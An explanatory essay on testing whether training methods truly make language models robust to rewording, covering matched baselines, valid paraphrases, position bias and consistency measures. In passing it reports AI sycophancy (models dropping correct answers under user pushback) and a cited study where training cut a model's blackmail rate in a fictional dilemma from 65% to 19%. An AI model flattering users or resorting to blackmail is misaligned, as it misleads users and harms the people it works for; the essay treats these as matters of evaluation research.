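# Testing whether a training method's robustness gains under paraphrase and perturbation are real

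## What a claim of robustness says

A large language model is a computer program that learns to process and produce language from very large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, the model processes an immense number of examples while a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but often poor at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, often requests paired with the responses they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and the training procedure rewards desirable ones and penalises undesirable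 ones.

A prompt is the input to a model, typically a question or instruction in text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of them that a model gets right. Many benchmarks word each question in only one way, but users phrase the same question differently, make typing errors or put the options in another order. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *Brittlebench* (2026) that such variations can change scores by as much as 21% of a model's average performance.

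Developers want to train this sensitivity away, and "robustness" is the usual word for the result. Bengio and colleagues define the term broadly, as safe behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks. Claims about robustness to prompt wording are narrower and easier to test. They concern what happens to a model's responses under a perturbation, a change to the prompt that ought to make no difference.

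### Stable answers and lasting dispositions

Some training methods are claimed to make a model keep its answer when the wording of a prompt changes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) target, among other problems, sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. They record the model's answer to an ordinary multiple-choice question, then add a remark in which the user favours a wrong option. They train the model to give the altered prompt its original answer, whether or not it was correct. If the method works, the remark no longer changes the answer. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, makes a similar claim about the phrasing of the instruction itself. Two of the paper's claims are typical of such papers: the new methods nearly halve the variance in a model's results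 on a single example, and they do so "at little cost to overall accuracy".

For other methods, the claim is about a disposition, a stable tendency to choose or act in a certain way. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, write about the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. A developer may want to instil honesty, or adherence to written principles, that carries over to situations the training examples never covered. Anthropic is explicit about this for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that the document plays a crucial role in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained three publicly available models to take on eleven personas, including a sarcastic,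 a loving and a malicious one, each from a list of about ten first-person statements. They report that the resulting character is more robust to prompts meant to break it than one produced by standing instructions or by direct intervention in the model's internal activity.

A developer who has trained a model to stop flattering users can say that its answers no longer depend on the user's opinion, which is a claim about stability, or that it has become more honest, which is a claim about its disposition. Irpan and colleagues favour the first description, and argue that some alignment problems are better viewed as matters of consistency than as a search for the best response. But a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without the user's remark is stable, and that alone does not make it honest. A disposition favours some answers over others, so evidence for it has to come from which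 option the model picks.

The evidence also has to come from a wider range of situations. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk-taking tests to 56 language models. They treat a profile as reflecting a real trait only if it holds across items, framings and tasks. Rewording one question is the mildest of these changes. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of how it will behave. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models frequently endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended impulsive actions to users who asked for advice. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a model could keep endorsing a set of rules in conversation after its choices had begun to go against them.

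Dispositions also come in degrees. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five commercial and open models under each of five opening instructions, four of which assigned a persona such as "utilitarian" or "corporate". The instruction accounted for 79% of the variance in value alignment scores and the model for 21%. The paper reasonably treats the 21% as a sign that dispositions persist across prompts, though an instruction of a few lines had a much larger effect. None of the variance can be attributed to a particular training method, because the models come from five companies and differ in many ways at once.

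### With the method and without it

Both claims are comparisons, even when a developer states them as facts about the finished model. "This method makes answers stable" means that the model's answers vary less with wording than they would have if the model had received the same training without the method. "This method instils honesty" means that the model acts honestly more often, whatever the wording, than it would have without the method. Researchers can't directly observe how the same model would have turned out without the method, so they build a matched baseline, which is a second model given the same training from the same starting point, except for the part that is supposed to cause the gain.

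Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come close to the ideal. They train models on documents that discuss a set of principles, vary the principles, and then apply identical fine-tuning. The models can end up with different values, and only the documents or chance can explain the difference. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained a base model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems and then on general chat transcripts, and compared it with a model that had skipped the stories. The stories reduced misconduct in fictional ethical dilemmas. A larger collection that also included documents about Anthropic's principles reduced the blackmail rate in one such scenario from 65% to 19%. However, a baseline that skips a step also gets less training. Baines and colleagues removed that difference by training their control model on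 the same amount of unrelated text.

The size of a claimed robustness gain depends on the baseline. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) compared three versions of code-generating models: the original, one fine-tuned on ordinary data, and one fine-tuned on deliberately perturbed data. On perturbed prompts, the original models were the least robust, those fine-tuned on ordinary data were more robust, and those fine-tuned on perturbed data were the most robust. Anyone who compared only the original models with those fine-tuned on perturbed data would credit the perturbations with the whole improvement, when ordinary fine-tuning accounts for part of it.

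The overstatement can be very large. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, scored responses from 0 to 1 by their overlap with reference answers. A small Llama model averaged 0.051 before fine-tuning and 0.479 after standard fine-tuning with one wording per dataset and no robustness ingredient. Maiya and colleagues made a different comparison when they tested resistance to hostile prompts, setting their training against other ways of producing the same persona. Their result supports choosing that training over the alternatives but doesn't show which ingredient of it produces the resistance.

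### An example in four percentages

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, testers give two models each question twice, once in its original wording (the clean prompt) and once reworded with the same meaning. The only difference between the models is that the trained model was trained with the method and the baseline was not.

| | Clean prompts | Reworded prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
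| Baseline | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Trained model | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Trained model's advantage | 8 points | 12 points | 4 points |

An announcement would probably lead with the 76%, or with the 12 points that separate it from the baseline's 64%. Neither figure is the robustness gain. The trained model is already 8 points ahead on clean prompts, where rewording plays no part, and a model that is simply better at the subject can be expected to carry some of that lead over to the reworded questions. Subtracting the 8 points from the 12 leaves 4. The drops lead to the same number, since the baseline loses 16 points and the trained model 12. With C for the clean score and R for the reworded score, the claimed gain is

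(C<sub>baseline</sub> − R<sub>baseline</sub>) − (C<sub>trained</sub> − R<sub>trained</sub>) = (80 − 64) − (88 − 76) = 4 points.

Economists call this a difference in differences. The baseline gives 160 fewer correct answers when the questions are reworded, and the trained model gives 120 fewer. The claim of robustness is about the difference between these two drops, which is 40 answers.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues used a similar pair of hypothetical models to make the point about image recognition. One model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the test images change, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the changed images but is less robust. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 real models and found that better performance on the standard test explained many apparent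 improvements in robustness.

A method can also shrink the drop while making the model worse. If a method took the model to 70% on clean prompts and 60% on reworded ones, the drop would shrink by 6 points to 10, but users would be worse off under both wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik found a milder version of this when they placed all the wordings of an example in the same training step. The spread between the best and worst wording narrowed, but mainly because the score on the best wording fell. Anyone who reports a drop should therefore report the clean score with it.

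The same table should be read differently when the claim is about a disposition. Suppose the percentages are the share of responses in which the model refuses to flatter the user. The claim is now that the trained model behaves differently from the baseline and continues to do so when the wording changes, so the relevant figures are the advantages of 8 and 12 points in the bottom row. If the trained model had scored 88% and 72%, both models would have lost 16 points and the robustness gain would be zero. The disposition claim would still have passed this test, because the method's effect would have been 8 points under both wordings. A developer who does not specify which claim is being tested can choose the more favorable reading afterwards.

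### Rival explanations

Suppose the 4 points are there in the data. The method may have produced them in the way its developers believe. At least seven other explanations could account for them, alone or in combination:

- Higher general accuracy: a model that knows more may lose fewer points without any special resistance to rewording, and on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 100%, the trained model's drop in the example is no smaller than the baseline's.
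- Extra training of any kind: more practice may help whatever its content, and Irpan and colleagues, who saw some scores on unaltered questions rise as well, suggest that one of their methods may have prepared the model for multiple-choice questions.
- Chance: a second training run or a different set of rewordings might yield 1 point or 7, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a single run per prompt cannot separate random variation from the effect of wording.
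- A scoring fault: the scorer, meaning whatever turns a response into a mark, may reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and the trained model may only have picked up the expected one.
- A change of style: responses may sound more principled while the decisions in them stay the same, a possibility that Maiya and colleagues invite when they describe their training as changing "manner over content".
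- Familiarity with the test's own perturbations: Kutasov and colleagues lowered misconduct in their test scenarios by training on similar ones, yet saw no reduction on separate measures that the training had not resembled.
- Indifference to all changes in the prompt: five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues examined gave the same numerical answer to every item of a personality questionnaire, including items with opposite meanings.

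These explanations have different consequences for the user. If general accuracy or additional training produced the 4 points, the model is better and the developer has only credited the wrong cause, which matters mostly to the next team that pays for the ingredient. If chance or scoring faults produced them, the model has not improved. Indifference is the worst case, because a model that ignores a harmless rewording for this reason will also ignore a changed dose in a medical question or a "not" in an instruction. It will still score well on a test made up entirely of harmless rewordings.

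## When a reworded prompt is still the same question

Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded prompts assumes that both versions ask the same question. If the rewording changes the question, a model that rightly changes its answer will be marked as less robust, and a training method that teaches it to ignore the change will look like an improvement. Testers therefore have to decide which changes leave the question the same before they measure robustness.

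### Paraphrase, reordering and light perturbation

A paraphrase expresses the same content in different words or with a different sentence structure. Reordering keeps the words but changes the order of the answer options, the given facts or the instructions. Light perturbations are surface changes such as typos, stray spaces, altered punctuation and padding (meaningless characters placed before and after the prompt). The table applies each change to a question from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

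| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface? |
| Paraphrase | Which option gives the best reason for the ice melting more quickly on metal? |
| Reordering | The option "Metal conducts heat better" moves from A to C |
| Typing error | Which option best expkains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface? |
| Spacing | Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the met al surface? |
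| Punctuation | Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface |
| Padding | """""Which option best explains why the ice melted faster on the metal surface?""""" |

A human reader hardly notices most of these, but a language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on mathematical word problems. It solved 84.5% of them without errors in the text and 56.9% when one word in ten had two neighbouring letters swapped. Adding fillers such as "um" made the prompts longer but lowered the score only to 84.0%.

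In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues sort changes into four groups: word-level edits, padding, paraphrases and augmentation, which adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation. The groups do not include reordering. These labels give little indication of how strong a change is. Tran (2026), whose software library *perturber* defines 68 edits, warns that "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typing error, whereas Zhu and colleagues report their main results with errors in one word in ten, so the performance drops in the two studies are not directly comparable.

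### The same right answer, with nothing missing

Romanou and colleagues treat a change as meaning-preserving if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. This test depends on the task, not on how similar the two texts look. For example, dropping an apostrophe preserves the meaning of a geography question but not of one about punctuation.

This works well where there is an answer key. Questions about dispositions often have none, so testers must list what a rewording has to preserve. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, built ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts that each pair a person or animal at little risk with an object about to be damaged. In one, rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must say which it would deal with first. The benchmark does not treat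 either choice as morally correct. A valid rewording has to keep the physical facts, the two possible actions and the length of the delay.

Even when a question has an answer key, a change that looks harmless can alter the question. If option C reads "Both A and B", shuffling the options makes those letters refer to different statements, and there may be no correct answer left. The tester then has to update the reference or exclude the question. Shuffling also destroys the order of a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". *Stance Drift* (2026), a study of how AI-mediated communication distorts messages, ran such a scale forwards and backwards, and one of its measures moved only from 0.570 to 0.584.

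The order of instructions often matters. "Cut this to fifty words, then translate it" can produce a different text from "translate this, then cut it to fifty words". Whether the order of facts matters depends on what else the prompt contains. *Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) gives three reports of a strengthening storm, ending with a port restricting ships, and argues that reversing them makes the restriction look premature. But each report includes a time, so a careful reader could restore the sequence and reach the original answer. Without the times, only the order of the reports would show what happened first. Order can also matter for linked questions. When *DERELAB* (2026) reversed two questions within a conversation, most of the models became less accurate on one of them, because their answer to the other had been helping them.

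Context usually corrects a typing error that produces another valid word, such as "there" for "their", but it rarely corrects a wrong number. If a typing error turns "14" into "41", the problem has a different solution. Zhu and colleagues note that a corrupted number is undetectable. Among mathematical problems that models had solved in their clean form, errors in a number led to wrong answers in 77% of cases, compared with 33% for errors elsewhere. The paper counts all of these wrong answers as fragility, but some are better described as correct answers to a new question, marked against the old answer. Romanou and colleagues avoid the problem by not adding typing errors to equations and mathematical expressions.

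In moral questions, the stakes can change while the choice stays the same. In one ProtectionBench scene, a healthy cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup slips towards a tiled floor. In a companion scene, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup drops towards a padded box. The choice in both is whether to deal with the cat or the cup first, but the danger has moved from the cup to the cat. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of responses to the main scenes and in all responses to the reversed ones, as it should if it follows the facts. A careless paraphrase could cause a smaller shift of the same kind by replacing "lead the dog under an awning" with "rescue the dog". Adding a moral principle is riskier still. When Li, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence giving living beings priority over property into the models' own reasoning, choices of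 the person or animal rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Factual reminders of the same length moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

### A rewording and an added remark

The Brittlebench criterion allows text to be added to a prompt as long as the correct answer doesn't change and no necessary information is lost. Adding a user's remark that "I think the answer is B" would therefore pass, even when B is wrong. But the result is not a paraphrase, because the remark gives the model new evidence of doubtful value and some social pressure to agree.

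*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a clear example of how an added remark can change the question. A word problem implies that Alex weighs 498 pounds and that two people together weigh 623. The altered version adds that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497. GPT-5.5 changed its total to 622 in nine of ten attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. All three models detected the conflict, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually took the remark as a correction to the data. That reading is defensible, so their changed answers don't show how either model would handle a paraphrase.

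Models also respond very differently to social pressure. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) had users challenge models' answers to questions about spatial and physical scenes. On the most direct question, Grok 4.6 gave in about 2% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave in 71% of the time. Irrelevant text can also change answers. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), distracting statements turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its total score barely changed.

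Results for added remarks and for Brittlebench's augmentation group should therefore be reported separately from results for paraphrases. When Tran had a language model compare prompts with and without an added persona or emotional appeal, the model often judged that the message had changed. A method such as that of Irpan and colleagues, which trains models to disregard a user's guess, might succeed at that without changing their sensitivity to wording.

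### Checking that the meaning survived

Testers usually have a language model compare the original and altered prompts, and ask people to check a sample. Romanou and colleagues checked the four edits they thought most likely to do damage: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to judge 100 examples of each edit on each of six benchmarks. The edit preserved the crucial information in 2,395 of the 2,400 cases, or 99.8%. The five failures involved changes such as splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" that related two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. A failure rate of 0.2% is far too low to explain an average drop of several points in benchmark scores.

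The 99.8% figure does not cover paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote those, and three annotators rated their quality from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The team mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to make sure the annotators used the whole scale.

A judge's verdict also depends on the question it is given. Tran asked a Llama model whether two texts had the same meaning, which is a stricter test than whether the answer stays the same. Only 74% of word-level edits passed, though the sample had only six source texts. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, because a judge's approval proves little when the two texts are nearly identical. Judges also make mistakes, and this one approved a pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

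Li, Chen and colleagues screened their paraphrases more strictly. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts under instructions to keep every physical fact and both actions, and to add no hazard, moral rule or third option. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently judged whether each rewrite had an equivalent meaning, kept the constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The team excluded any rewrite that either judge objected to, which left 262. They did not repair the 23 rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers in the selection. They also read 50 of the paraphrases and found no change of meaning, although zero errors in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. A further weakness is that GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models they tested.

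Discarding questions that are hard to reword safely also helps prevent faulty paraphrases. For *RoParQ*, a benchmark of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, Choi (2025) discarded fill-in-the-blank items, questions of fewer than ten words and questions of more than three sentences. These and other filters left 31,610 of 141,947 questions. Choi then kept a question only if a small Llama model answered one or two of its three wordings perfectly, but not the rest. This step is more doubtful because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the question produces the same pattern, so the selection will have increased the share of any faulty paraphrases that remained.

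### How much each kind of change costs

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of edits, they report how far the score fell from the clean score under the most damaging edit.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
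| Padding | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Augmentation | 1.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points |

These figures are worst cases, and the word-level group had more chances to produce a large drop because it includes six edits, compared with three kinds of paraphrase. Claude's 6.5-point loss came from random runs of spaces; it lost 4.3 points with typing errors. GPT-5's paraphrase figure is very uncertain. Recomputing it with different mixes of the six benchmarks gave a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 also lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. That includes adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points. Losses this similar may share a cause other than the wording, such as a difference between the clean run and the others.

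The results look worse when a model has to write code. Word-level edits cut Qwen-32B's score on a programming benchmark from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the broken words into its program, which then failed to run. The instructions were still intelligible, so this counts as a real failure under the criterion, although the model failed by copying the errors rather than by misunderstanding the instructions.

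Typing errors still lower the scores of the newer models that researchers have tested. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks with errors in one word in ten. Its average score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. With reasoning mode on, its average without errors was almost the same, at 90.5%, but the drops grew to 14.7 and 8.7 points. In Brittlebench, by contrast, written reasoning had slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

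The newest evidence on paraphrases concerns choices rather than accuracy. On the 262 ProtectionBench pairs, the share of responses that put the low-risk person or animal first fell by 3.0 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.1 in Kimi K3 and 5.6 in Jev 1.13, and rose by 2.1 in GLM 5.3 Flash. All four intervals include zero. Jev's interval runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so the test could have missed a large effect in that model.

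A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on one benchmark by only 0.9 points, from 38.3% to 37.4%, but the mismatch rate was 13.9%. The number of failures found also depends on how many paraphrases are tested. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found failures on 84 questions when it tested one paraphrase of each, and on 182 when it counted a failure on any of five paraphrases.

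### The order of options and premises

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes how a small model, Phi-3-mini, answered a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off. The correct option, "heat", came first, and the model chose A. The testers then moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, but the model still chose A every time. A benchmark that used only the original order would have scored its answer as correct.

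Shuffling the answer options affects larger models much less. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), it changed the outcome for 0.5% to 6.2% of LSAT questions in frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and for 25% to 30% in small models. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, which suggests they were guessing more than favoring one position.

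Position bias is also easier to detect at some levels of accuracy than at others. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Tamba tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there are too few errors for a bias to show. So if a training method raises accuracy from 90% to 97%, position bias may seem to vanish even though the method did nothing to reduce it.

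Models were once very sensitive to the order of premises, the facts from which they must draw a conclusion. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance dropped by over 30% when premises did not appear in the order in which the reasoning used them. Newer results show smaller effects. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reshuffling the premises of spatial puzzles changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that shuffling even helped on one family of logic problems, because it broke up misleading groups of related statements.

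Rewriting the spatial premises as well as reshuffling them lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9 to 11 points. Some of the rewrites reversed the relation, changing "the lamp is in front of the chair" to "the chair is behind the lamp", for example. This rewording meets the criterion because the answer stays the same, but it can make the question harder because the model may have to turn the relation around before using it.

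### Paraphrases written by a model

Rewording can also make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why paraphrasing lowered scores so little for most of the models they tested and raised them for some. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43.5% on the original questions to 46.7% on GPT-4o's free paraphrases. The models may be robust to paraphrase, but GPT-4o may also have replaced odd or clumsy wording with standard phrasing, or the tested models may do better on text that a model wrote.

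Some indirect evidence supports the idea of standardisation. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of an instruction for rating how exposed work tasks are to automation. Under each paraphrase, 96% to 98% of the ratings fell within one step of the original rating. The three paraphrases agreed more closely with each other, with ratings within one step for 99.8% of tasks. They may have shared a style that the original lacked, but they may equally have lost the same nuance. Romanou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which instructions paraphrased by people consistently lowered performance. However, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points with model-written paraphrases, so these are not easier for every model.

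A model may have an advantage on paraphrases it wrote itself. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the paraphrases in *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) and was also one of the systems tested, so the paper reports its paraphrase results separately. On the paraphrases, GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude 74, so any advantage was not enough to put Claude ahead.

Comparing the trained model with a matched baseline removes part of the problem, because both models answer the same paraphrases and benefit from any easier wording. But if the paraphrases are so easy that the baseline loses almost nothing, the comparison will show little or no gain even for a method that does reduce sensitivity to wording. And if the same model wrote both the training examples and the test paraphrases, the trained model has an advantage over the baseline. Using several paraphrase writers,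 including some humans, reduces both risks.

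## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Once the rewordings are valid, testers mark the model's answer to each question under each wording and then have to summarize the marks in a number. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The table below uses invented data, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
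|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Accuracy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The model scores 67% under every wording, which suggests that wording doesn't matter. But two of the three questions switch between right and wrong.

### Scores under each template

Suppose the wordings are m templates, each applied to every question, and A<sub>j</sub> is the accuracy under template j. The common measures are then as follows.

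| Measure | Formula | A case that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | M = (A<sub>1</sub> + … + A<sub>m</sub>) / m | A model that scores 100% under half the templates and 60% under the rest has the same mean as one that scores 80% under all of them |
| Worst-template score | min A<sub>j</sub> | One template triggers a scoring fault, and a robust model looks fragile |
| Best-template score | max A<sub>j</sub> | A model that scores 90% under one template and 40% under nine others looks excellent |
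| Spread | max A<sub>j</sub> − min A<sub>j</sub> | A model that guesses among four options scores about 25% under every template and has almost no spread |
| Standard deviation across templates | √(mean of (A<sub>j</sub> − M)²) | The model in the first table has a standard deviation of zero |

The worst score, the best score and the spread also depend on how many templates the testers try. Adding a template can lower the worst score or widen the spread, but never the reverse, so these figures are comparable only between models tested on the same templates. The standard deviation uses all the scores and is less affected by a single extreme one.

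Spread has two more weaknesses. It shrinks when the best score falls, as it did for one training schedule that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested. It also counts improvements as instability. Romanou and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B scored 64.7% on clean prompts and between 66.6% and 67.0% on three kinds of paraphrase. The spread is 2.4 points even though every kind of paraphrase raised the score.

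If each question has its own paraphrases instead, "wording 2" of one question is unrelated to "wording 2" of another, so a worst-template score means little. Testers can then count a question as right only if the model answers every wording correctly. In the first table, this gives 33%, half the worst-template score.

Real models can show the same pattern as the invented one. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on tasks that require calling software tools. It reports that accuracy stayed within a narrow range across prompt variants, but results on individual tasks differed much more between variants than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

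### Consistency and flipped answers

Measures calculated question by question catch these changes. Choi proposes one called XParaCon. For each question, Choi calculates the model's accuracy on each of three wordings, using several orders of the answer options, and takes the standard deviation s<sub>i</sub> of the three accuracies. For n questions,

XParaCon = −log<sub>2</sub>((s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>) / n).

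An XParaCon score one unit higher means the average standard deviation is half as large. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to check its answers against a paraphrase raised its XParaCon on general knowledge from 2.186 to 2.629, so the average standard deviation fell from about 22 percentage points to 16.

XParaCon can rise while a model becomes less accurate. On mathematics, the same kind of fine-tuning raised Llama's XParaCon from 1.924 to 2.316 but cut its accuracy from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral-7B answered only 34.4% of the mathematics questions correctly, yet its XParaCon of 2.728 was higher than Llama's before or after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy to 40.5%, its XParaCon fell to 2.617.

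Choi selected questions on which the original Llama model was inconsistent. This also favoured Llama, because almost any change to that model could be expected to make it look more consistent on those questions. On general knowledge, Llama gained 0.44, compared with 0.19 for Mistral and 0.07 for Qwen3-4B, which were not used in the selection. On mathematics, however, Qwen gained almost as much as Llama, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

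A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes:

F = (questions with at least two different answers) / (all questions).

The share of questions that flip, meaning that at least one paraphrase changes the answer, grows with the number of paraphrases tested. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question with four paraphrases, one of which changes the answer. The question counts as 100% flipped, but only 25% of its original-paraphrase pairs disagree. In *PSF-Med* (2026), the medical model MedGemma-4B gave different answers in 4.8% of such pairs, and 12.4% of questions flipped with three paraphrases each. If each paraphrase had an independent 4.8% chance of changing the answer, ten paraphrases would flip about 39% of questions without any change in the model.

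Some studies compare the original answer with the majority answer across the paraphrases. If two out of five paraphrases change the answer, the majority still agrees with the original, so the comparison doesn't count those changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* therefore reports changes on individual paraphrases as well as changes in the majority answer. It also separates right answers that become wrong from wrong answers that become right, which a plain flip rate combines.

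A model that answers "A" to every question gets the best possible score on all these measures of consistency, even though it gets only 25% right on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly across the positions. If the options stay in a fixed order, no paraphrase changes its answer, so its flip rate is zero. Its accuracy is also the same under every wording of a question, so the average standard deviation is zero and its XParaCon is infinite.

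*One Bias Score, Two Factors* avoids this by rotating the options and tracking which statement the model chooses, whatever its letter. The model that always answers "A" then picks a different statement each time and flips on every question. But a model that always chooses the same wrong statement still has a flip rate of zero. The paper also tested a technique that combines a model's probabilities for one order of the options with those for the reverse order. This stopped the flipping on about a third of the questions where it had occurred, but on some of those the model now consistently chose a wrong answer.

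Flip rates also depend heavily on accuracy. If a question has K options and the tester shows all K rotations, a model whose answer flips must be wrong in at least one of them. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed K(1 − A), where A is accuracy across all rotations. On a four-option test, raising accuracy from 90% to 97% lowers this ceiling from 40% to 12%. Across 41 publicly available models or training checkpoints and 12 benchmarks, the paper found a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. The link held even where the ceiling had no effect. Flips were most common when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, so a method that makes a model more knowledgeable will probably reduce flips whether or not it targets them.

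Measures based only on right and wrong marks miss something else. As Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, point out, they treat a model that repeats one wrong answer like a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. Their own index uses the probabilities of whole responses. If y<sub>j</sub> is the model's response to wording x<sub>j</sub>, and L<sub>j</sub> is the length of that response in tokens, each pair of wordings contributes

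|ln(P(y<sub>j</sub> given x<sub>i</sub>) / P(y<sub>j</sub> given x<sub>j</sub>))| / L<sub>j</sub>,

and the index is the average over all pairs. It can register a loss of confidence before the answer itself changes. But a model that is certain of "A" every time gets the ideal score of zero here too. Consistency figures need an accuracy figure beside them, and Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, report agreement between wordings together with the mean score and its standard deviation.

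### Question difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Marks vary for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of a question cause errors that others don't. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y<sub>ij</sub> be the mark for question i under wording j, p<sub>i</sub> the share of wordings under which the model gets question i right, and p the overall accuracy. The distance between any mark and the overall accuracy has two parts:

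Y<sub>ij</sub> − p = (p<sub>i</sub> − p) + (Y<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the table gives the total variance V. The product of the two parts drops out, because the distances Y<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub> add up to zero within each question. Since every mark is 0 or 1, the variance within question i is p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>). This leaves

V = mean of (p<sub>i</sub> − p)² + mean of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) = V<sub>item</sub> + V<sub>prompt</sub>.

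The first table has p = 2/3 and question averages of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so

- V<sub>item</sub> = ((1/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)²) / 3 = 1/18
- V<sub>prompt</sub> = (0 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/6
- V = 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, which equals p(1 − p), as it should.

The brittleness score is V<sub>prompt</sub>/V, which is 75% here. The spread across wordings was zero for the same marks. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues sum each variance component across the benchmarks before dividing. They attribute to perturbations roughly half the variance for most of the open models they tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

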